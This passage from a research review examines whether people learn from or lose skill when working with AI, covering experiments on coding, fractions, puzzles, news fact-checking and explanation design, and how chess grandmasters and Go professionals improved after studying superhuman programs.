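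| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers who worked without AI. The seven who asked only conceptual questions made many errors but fixed them on their own, and they were faster than everyone except those who let the AI write everything.

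These patterns don't show that asking better questions causes people to learn more. Engineers who were curious about Trio probably asked more conceptual questions and would have done better on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny. Letting the AI write the code and then asking about it seems far better than just letting it write the code, but only two people did the former and four did the latter.

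Engineers who had the AI check their code scored lowest and took longest, though they may have been struggling from the start. Their scores are still a reason to be cautious about giving trainees an AI critic, because a trainee can fix every fault it flags without learning to find faults unaided.

The quiz came straight after the task, so it measured what people understood that day. A test weeks later might have shown a smaller or larger gap.

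### Do people give up sooner?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some had the language model GPT-5 available beside the problems. In the fraction experiments, they could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the AI disappeared without warning and all participants worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

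| Last three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after working with AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, after working without AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after working with AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, after working without AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. In all, exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members.

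In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. Six points is still a noticeable loss after 15 minutes with an AI.

How people used the AI seemed to matter here as well. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked without AI. Both groups had done about equally well beforehand, so prior ability is a less likely explanation, but they chose how to use the AI.

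People who asked GPT-5 for answers may also have received less feedback. Everyone who submitted a wrong answer to a fraction problem saw the correct solution. People who copied GPT-5's answers were rarely wrong, so they seldom saw where their own reasoning would have failed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, and then find working without AI unusually slow. This would be worrying for experts, who have to persist with a difficult check when the draft already looks finished. But participants in the fraction experiments earned the same however many problems they solved, and some may just have been annoyed to lose the AI. A doctor who is responsible for a letter has stronger reasons to keep going than they did.

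### Time spent thinking alone

People can use AI and still improve. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to 124 American graduates recruited online. Each puzzle had five rules that allowed only one ordering of six objects. Participants worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed one object's position and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points from the one point they could earn for solving the puzzle. The simulated AI was always right, and participants saw the correct solution after every puzzle.

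The researchers measured skill as correctly placed objects per minute. It rose by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 among those with expensive hints and 1.32 among those with cheap hints. This order fits the idea that AI use gets in the way of practice, but even the largest difference, between no AI and cheap hints, could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern in how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. One extra minute of independent work, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of hints people requested did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for starting ability. Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three hints may therefore learn more than someone who asks for one immediately.

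This pattern is also uncertain. The estimated benefit of independent work was only just distinguishable from zero, and people who enjoy puzzles may both think for longer and learn faster. But the pattern fits the results for engineers and for fractions, where people who kept working on the problem did about as well as people without AI.

People's scores while working with the AI were a poor measure of their skill. Predictions of final scores based on the AI phase were too high for people who had taken hints and too low for those who had not.

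In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found that people kept some of the benefit of AI after they could no longer use it. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria. Participants had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution, and about half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone explained the cause of the problem and answered two multiple-choice questions.

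In both education groups, people who had used the assistant did no worse on these follow-up questions than those who had not. Among people with less education, assistant users scored higher by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). The gain on the email itself had been 1.24. Among people with more education, the follow-up gain was 0.07 and could be due to chance.

The benefit depended heavily on how long people had spent on the task. The table covers only people with AI and compares each group with those who spent little time and asked for little help.

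| How people with AI worked | Score on the email | Score on the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Much AI help, more time | +1.88 | +0.73 |
| Much AI help, less time | +1.97 | +0.07 |

The two groups sent equally good emails, so their boss could not have told from the emails who understood the problem. However, people chose how long to spend, so those who remembered more may have done so because they were more interested.

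Cruces and colleagues call the gain carry-over rather than learning because the follow-up concerned the same problem and came immediately afterwards. Someone who remembered the AI's diagnosis could just repeat it. A trial with a new business problem would test whether people had become better at diagnosis. The result is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's, since a person can remember an AI's conclusion and still be unable to find a fault in code.

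### A month of fact-checking with a chatbot

In most of these experiments, people used AI to do a task, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to verification. Sixty-seven adults in the United States and Britain judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

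The chatbot searched the web and argued for the answer it judged correct. The researchers had removed the six items it got wrong in testing, so it should nearly always have been right. People's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when they had its help, but their accuracy on new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

Accuracy at the start of a session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. That accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7), so the evidence that people learned nothing useful is stronger than the evidence that they became worse.

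The study also had no group that judged news for a month without the chatbot, so boredom or harder later items may explain the fall in accuracy at the end of sessions. That fall occurred almost entirely on fake items, while accuracy on real ones held steady. If tired participants had guessed at random, accuracy would have fallen on both, but they might instead have started calling everything real.

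These participants gave their own answers first, and a reliable chatbot then told them whether they were right and why. That seems to be most of what people need in order to learn, but 12 discussions in a month is very little practice. The explanations may also have been hard to reuse. If the chatbot exposes a fake by searching for the headline, the user learns that this item is fake but not what to look for in the next picture.

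Rani and colleagues looked for kinds of conversation that might help people learn more. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before the session's conversation (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). Because accuracy was measured before the conversation, people who were already good at spotting fakes may have prompted more guiding questions, rather than learning from them. They also compared many kinds of conversation, so some of the correlations probably arose by chance.

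### Explanations without an answer

People can skip an explanation if the answer is printed beside it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether giving people the explanation without the answer would help them learn. Participants saw two meals and chose which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. The researchers asked three questions about each fact: one to measure what people already knew, one with or without a simulated AI's help, and one to measure what they had learned.

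| What the AI provided | Participants | Better choices with AI? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation, after people made their own choice | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Someone who reads that avocados are a major source of fat still has to notice which meal contains avocado, a small step that requires her to use the fact. Gajos and Mamykina did not measure mental effort directly, so this account of why the explanations worked is an inference from the results.

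Deciding first did not help people learn, which is surprising because it forces them to produce an answer. In earlier research with the same kind of task, people did learn from a nearly identical sequence in which they answered, heard whether they were right and read a short explanation. One difference is that the researchers in the 2022 experiments described the AI as usually but not always right. People may learn less from an explanation when it comes with a suggestion they can accept or ignore than when it comes with a definite result.

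Whatever its other benefits, having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer may therefore not teach them anything.

Gajos and Mamykina also describe a study of navigation aids by Dey and colleagues. Two designs showed people their location on a map, and one added arrows for each turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned more about their surroundings without the arrows. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result, in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that worked more like a tutor partly prevented the harm.

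An AI that withholds its answer is less useful when people want the answer itself, as when a doctor needs a draft letter to edit. She could still see the relevant entries from the record before the draft and decide what they imply. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is somewhat reassuring about accuracy, because crowd workers who saw quoted evidence without a verdict did not over-rely on the AI. The simulated AI in the nutrition experiments was always right, so those experiments don't show whether people learn the mistake when an explanation is wrong.

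### Explaining the difference from a likely mistake

If the interface does show a recommendation, its explanation can focus on what the person probably missed. Suppose an AI recommends swimming to someone with sore knees, and most people would have suggested running. An ordinary explanation lists all the benefits of swimming: it improves fitness, burns energy and is easy on the knees. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons swimming is better than running. Running also improves fitness and burns energy, so the explanation includes only that swimming is easier on the knees.

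*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains exercise recommendations by contrasting them with people's likely choices. One model chooses the best exercise, and another predicts what an average person would choose. The software identifies how the two choices differ, and a language model turns those differences into an explanation.

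The researchers randomly assigned 628 people to five groups. One group worked without AI, and one saw ordinary explanations. The other three saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice the system predicted they would make, a random alternative, or the choice they had actually made. People who saw contrasts with their predicted choice improved more at making decisions alone than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

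This result is useful, but ordinary explanations are a low standard for comparison, since people in the nutrition experiments learned nothing from explanations that came with a recommendation. Those explanations were also contrastive, so contrast does not guarantee learning. Contrast may matter more in tasks with many options, where people need help seeing which difference is important.

The benefit of predicting people's mistakes is less certain. People learned more from contrasts with their predicted choice than from contrasts with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Learning did not differ significantly when the contrast was with their actual choice instead, though people felt less competent and less in control when they had to choose first. Predicting the choice therefore seems to spare them that step with little loss of learning.

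An average person's likely mistakes are a poor predictor of an expert's, so a system for dermatologists would have to predict what a dermatologist would think, and perhaps what the particular dermatologist using it tends to miss. The software could learn this from her earlier corrections and from planted errors that she failed to catch. The experiment measured only short-term learning, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

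### Learning when to trust the AI

People who work with AI can learn about the AI as well as the task. For example, a radiologist may find out that the software often mistakes old scars for tumours. This would help her check its output even if she became no better at reading images without it.

Berger and colleagues examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and found that researchers had rarely given people the chance to learn while working with AI. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case, and only three of those papers tracked how people's use of the AI changed.

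The table shows how person and AI together compared with whichever did better alone, on the scale Vaccaro and colleagues used. Negative numbers mean the combination did worse.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Experiments in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Feedback made no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn whether an explanation is a sign that the AI is right. If the AI highlights a scar and the radiologist then learns that the patient had no tumour, she can be more suspicious of the next highlighted scar. If she never learns the result, the highlight only makes the AI's answer look better supported.

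This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons and is not clearly above zero, although the difference between +0.30 and −0.31 is better supported. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others not to, so the experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or better-suited AI. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers accounted for other features of the experiments one at a time, but features they did not record could still explain the difference.

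The re-analysis also measured performance only with the AI, so some of the benefit may come from people learning to follow a better AI more often. In the three experiments with enough detail to check, people did follow a better AI more often over time when they had useful signals.

### What predicts learning, and does it apply to experts?

Across the experiments, neither producing an answer nor receiving feedback was enough.

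| Experiment | Did people have to reach their own answer? | Did they find out the right answer? | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | No | Yes, after a wrong answer | Worse than people who had no AI |
| Rani and colleagues | Yes, before the chat | Only from the chatbot | No improvement |
| Gajos and Mamykina, deciding first | Yes, before the recommendation | Only from the AI | No improvement |
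| Gajos and Mamykina, explanation only | Yes, using the explanation | No | Improvement |
| Wu and colleagues | Partly, since each hint placed one object | Yes | Improvement, perhaps less than without AI |

The best predictor of learning seems to be whether people have to use the information in front of them to reach an answer. Participants who saw only an explanation had to do this, as did engineers who asked conceptual questions and then wrote the code themselves. People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can stop thinking once it appears. This interpretation fits the results, but only Gajos and Mamykina tested it directly, by changing the interface and measuring learning, and they used short questions about food.

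None of these experiments tested experts checking AI outputs in their own field. Shen and Tamkin's engineers came closest, but they were mostly junior and were writing code with an unfamiliar tool. The other participants were recruited online or through survey companies. Jain and colleagues' crowd workers checked claims, but their improvement over successive rounds may partly reflect weaker raters dropping out. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no clear lasting gain.

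Experts might learn more from a single error than these participants did, because they can connect it to what they already know. A cardiologist who sees that an AI has misread a heart tracing may recognise what other tracings it would misread. But she also has less to learn, so most drafts will contain nothing new to her.

A trainee has more to gain and is easier to protect. She could list what the letter must contain before she reads the draft. Her supervisor could then show her the errors she missed, including some planted deliberately, and ask her to explain each one before revealing the correction. This would restore much of the practice she loses when AI writes the draft, but it would take up some of the time the draft saves. To test whether this routine works, a hospital would have to randomly assign trainees to it or to ordinary checking, and months later have both groups write letters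 for new patients without AI.

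## Can experts learn from a system that outperforms them?

Chess and Go are good games for studying this question because the best programs are much stronger than any person and can grade every move a person makes. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has passed a rating of 3,900, while Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

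The programs also play moves that people would not consider. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) recounts that when AlphaGo, an earlier version, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move. Professionals still compete without the programs, so if they have learned from such moves, it should show in their own games.

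### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Chess players usually learn from a program by using it to analyze one position at a time. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract general ideas that they could teach. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and its search looks ahead along possible lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already reported many familiar chess ideas in those numbers, but Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones.

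They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. A position's score on the concept is

score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

For each starting position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. Software then looks for weights that score the selected line above a rejected line at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero.

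Suppose a layer has only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred moves and 2, 3 and 4 after the rejected ones. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the preferred moves a score of 5 and the rejected ones a score of 3, so the second number may reflect the plan's goal. But weights of 0, 0 and −1 would also score the preferred moves higher. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected ones, which rules out more possible weights. They also ran the comparison in reverse to find things a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

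The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The researchers tested whether another model could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped significantly less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

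**Is it new?** The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in grandmasters' games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

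A concept passes the novelty test if it fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so some player may still have thought of it. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts as unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements.

The concepts also come without names or descriptions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The most valuable ideas may therefore be the hardest to put into words. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching with examples.

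### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The students were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles to use before and after the teaching, and didn't tell the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

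| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, so AlphaZero can then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally considered a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

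Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, about a seventh of the gain. This standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

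A larger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the AI student, had no comparison group. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Without that comparison, the improvement might come from easier puzzles in the second test or from players getting used to an unusual exercise. The grandmasters may also have learned something much simpler than the concepts. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move is wrong, a strong player might stop playing it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for surprising ideas. However, the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that even such players had something to learn about the kind of answer AlphaZero would give.

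The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which is fair because they didn't test whether the players remembered the ideas later or used them against opponents.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger record of what professionals do in real competition. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. A program called KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move KataGo would have chosen:

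decision quality = 100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the quality is 97%.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their database:

novelty = 60 − the number of that move

A game that departs from all earlier games at move 10 therefore scores 50, and one that does so at move 25 scores 35.

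Decision quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Games also began to depart from earlier ones sooner, even though this gets harder as the database of past games grows. The table shows average decision quality after accounting for differences between players and between stages of the game. The average for other moves before strong AI arrived is set to zero.

| | Before strong AI | After |
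|---|---|---|
| The first new move of each game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move adds up to roughly 18 points over the opening, unless the opponent has improved too.

The new moves improved nearly twice as much as the others, but they were still slightly worse on average. Each game has only one, so their extra improvement adds only about 0.01 points to the average quality of all moves. Novelty in this sense can't directly explain much of the overall rise. It might do so indirectly if an unusual early move leads to positions that players have studied with AI. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement, although the paper's title implies that it did.

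### Did players just memorise the programs' moves?

Some copying seems likely. Brinkmann and colleagues note that human moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017, when such programs became available to the public. Memorising openings would raise the quality and novelty of players' moves without improving their understanding of the game.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

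- They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These replies had improved as well.
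- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before the programs appeared. Copied sequences would then no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these results make pure memorisation unlikely. They don't exclude copying from other programs, since a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be another program's recommendation. A player could also have memorised a local pattern that works in many positions. That is closer to what a teacher would call learning, though it doesn't require understanding why the pattern works.

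The programs may also have changed how hard people worked. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee said it had made him realise that he "must study Go more". If other professionals felt the same, some of the improvement could come from extra study. The measure may also favour players who adopt KataGo's style, because KataGo evaluates the moves. It may undervalue a move that is slightly inferior against perfect play but excellent against a tired human opponent.

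### Seeing the move or seeing the analysis

AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, so professionals had to guess the reasons for them. Leela Zero, a free program that became available in October 2017, displayed several candidate moves for any position, along with the chance of winning after each and the predicted continuation.

In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the Go program Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. On average, a player's move gave a chance of winning 3.52 percentage points lower than the program's choice. This gap shrank only slightly after AlphaGo's victory but much more after Leela Zero's release.

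Almost all of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the gap stayed about the same. Openings resemble one another, so players can reuse what they learn, whereas the middle of a game is usually unlike any they have studied.

The timing supports the idea that seeing the analysis helps people learn, but Leela Zero differed from AlphaGo in other ways too. A professional could use it to review her own mistakes, play against it regularly and test what would happen after a different move. She could have done most of this even if it had shown only its preferred move. The second period was also longer, and players may have needed time to learn from AlphaGo's games. To isolate the effect of the analysis, researchers would have to give some players the full display and others the same program with only its moves visible.

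Military service provides better evidence that access to the programs mattered. Some South Korean professionals had no access to AI during their 18 to 24 months of service. Shin, Kim and Kim found that players with access improved significantly after the open programs appeared, while those without access did not. This makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a general change in Korean Go. But soldiers have less time to practise and fewer colleagues to study with, so they might have improved less anyway.

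In *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, Treacy (2025) describes a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that players made better decisions once they could use AI. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports a gain of just over half a percentage point within a year, levelling off at about two points in less than two years. In an earlier version of that analysis, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi and colleagues, 2023), players at every level improved, but younger and less skilled players gained more. Older experts may have less left to learn, or they may find it harder to abandon habits that have worked for decades.

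### Which conditions do other professions share?

A professional Go player knows who won, can use a Go program to find out within seconds which moves were mistakes, and has hours to study them. She also has to play tournaments unaided, so she is likely to lose if she has only watched the program and not learned from it. Other professionals have some of these advantages but seldom all of them.

| | Medicine | Law | Science and mathematics |
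|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outcome | Sometimes, as when a biopsy confirms cancer | Seldom, since a case also turns on its facts, the judge and the other side | Yes for a formal proof, less often for an experiment |
| Fast feedback | Days for a biopsy, years for a missed cancer, sometimes never | Months or years for a lawsuit, and most contracts never reach court | Minutes for software that checks a proof, often months for an experiment |
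| Unaided performance that counts | Mainly in exams and when the AI fails | In part, as when a lawyer answers a judge's questions | Seldom |
| Time to study the AI's work | Little during a clinic | Limited by deadlines and fees | Often more |

Some medical tasks are fairly similar to Go as settings for learning from AI. A hospital could let radiologists review images with confirmed diagnoses, see what the AI noticed, and then read new images alone. Routine use provides much less of this practice. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for instance, the less experienced doctors' gains did not clearly persist without the AI. The AI's boxes showed them where to look, much as AlphaGo's games showed players where to play, but the doctors were examining a patient and had little time to study. The comparison is loose because finding polyps and planning a game are very different skills, but the trial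 fits the Go evidence that access to strong answers may not be enough for learning.

In law, it is often hard to establish that an AI system outperforms lawyers. Lawyers can quickly check whether a case exists and whether an AI has described it accurately. It is harder to tell whether an argument was the best one available, because nobody can replay the trial with a different argument. A lawyer who imitates a confident-sounding system may therefore be learning its style instead of better judgment.

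Mathematics has the clearest outcomes. A mathematician can study a formal proof that Lean has accepted and know that it is correct, although she still needs a faithful explanation she can follow. But she doesn't usually have to prove the next theorem without AI, so she has less reason to learn its methods than a Go player, who has to compete without it.

Go players also learn from an AI that is seldom wrong, whereas the AI in Taib and colleagues' study sometimes missed cancers. Radiologists who treated such an AI's marks as lessons could learn to overlook the kinds of cancer it misses. A medical teaching tool would therefore need confirmed diagnoses as well as the model's output.

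The same is true of concepts extracted from a medical model. Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could work for other systems, but they tested it only in chess. A scan has no preferred and rejected lines of play, so researchers would have to find some other contrast, such as images from patients who turned out to have a disease and images from patients who didn't.

The filters for teachable and new patterns would also be less reliable in radiology. Suppose a model predicts cancer partly from traces left by a particular scanner, because the hospital that owns it treats sicker patients. Another model could easily learn this pattern, and no radiology textbook would contain it, so it could pass both filters. But it would be useless at a hospital that uses the same scanner for every patient. Before teaching such a pattern to radiologists, researchers would have to check it against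 confirmed diagnoses from other hospitals.
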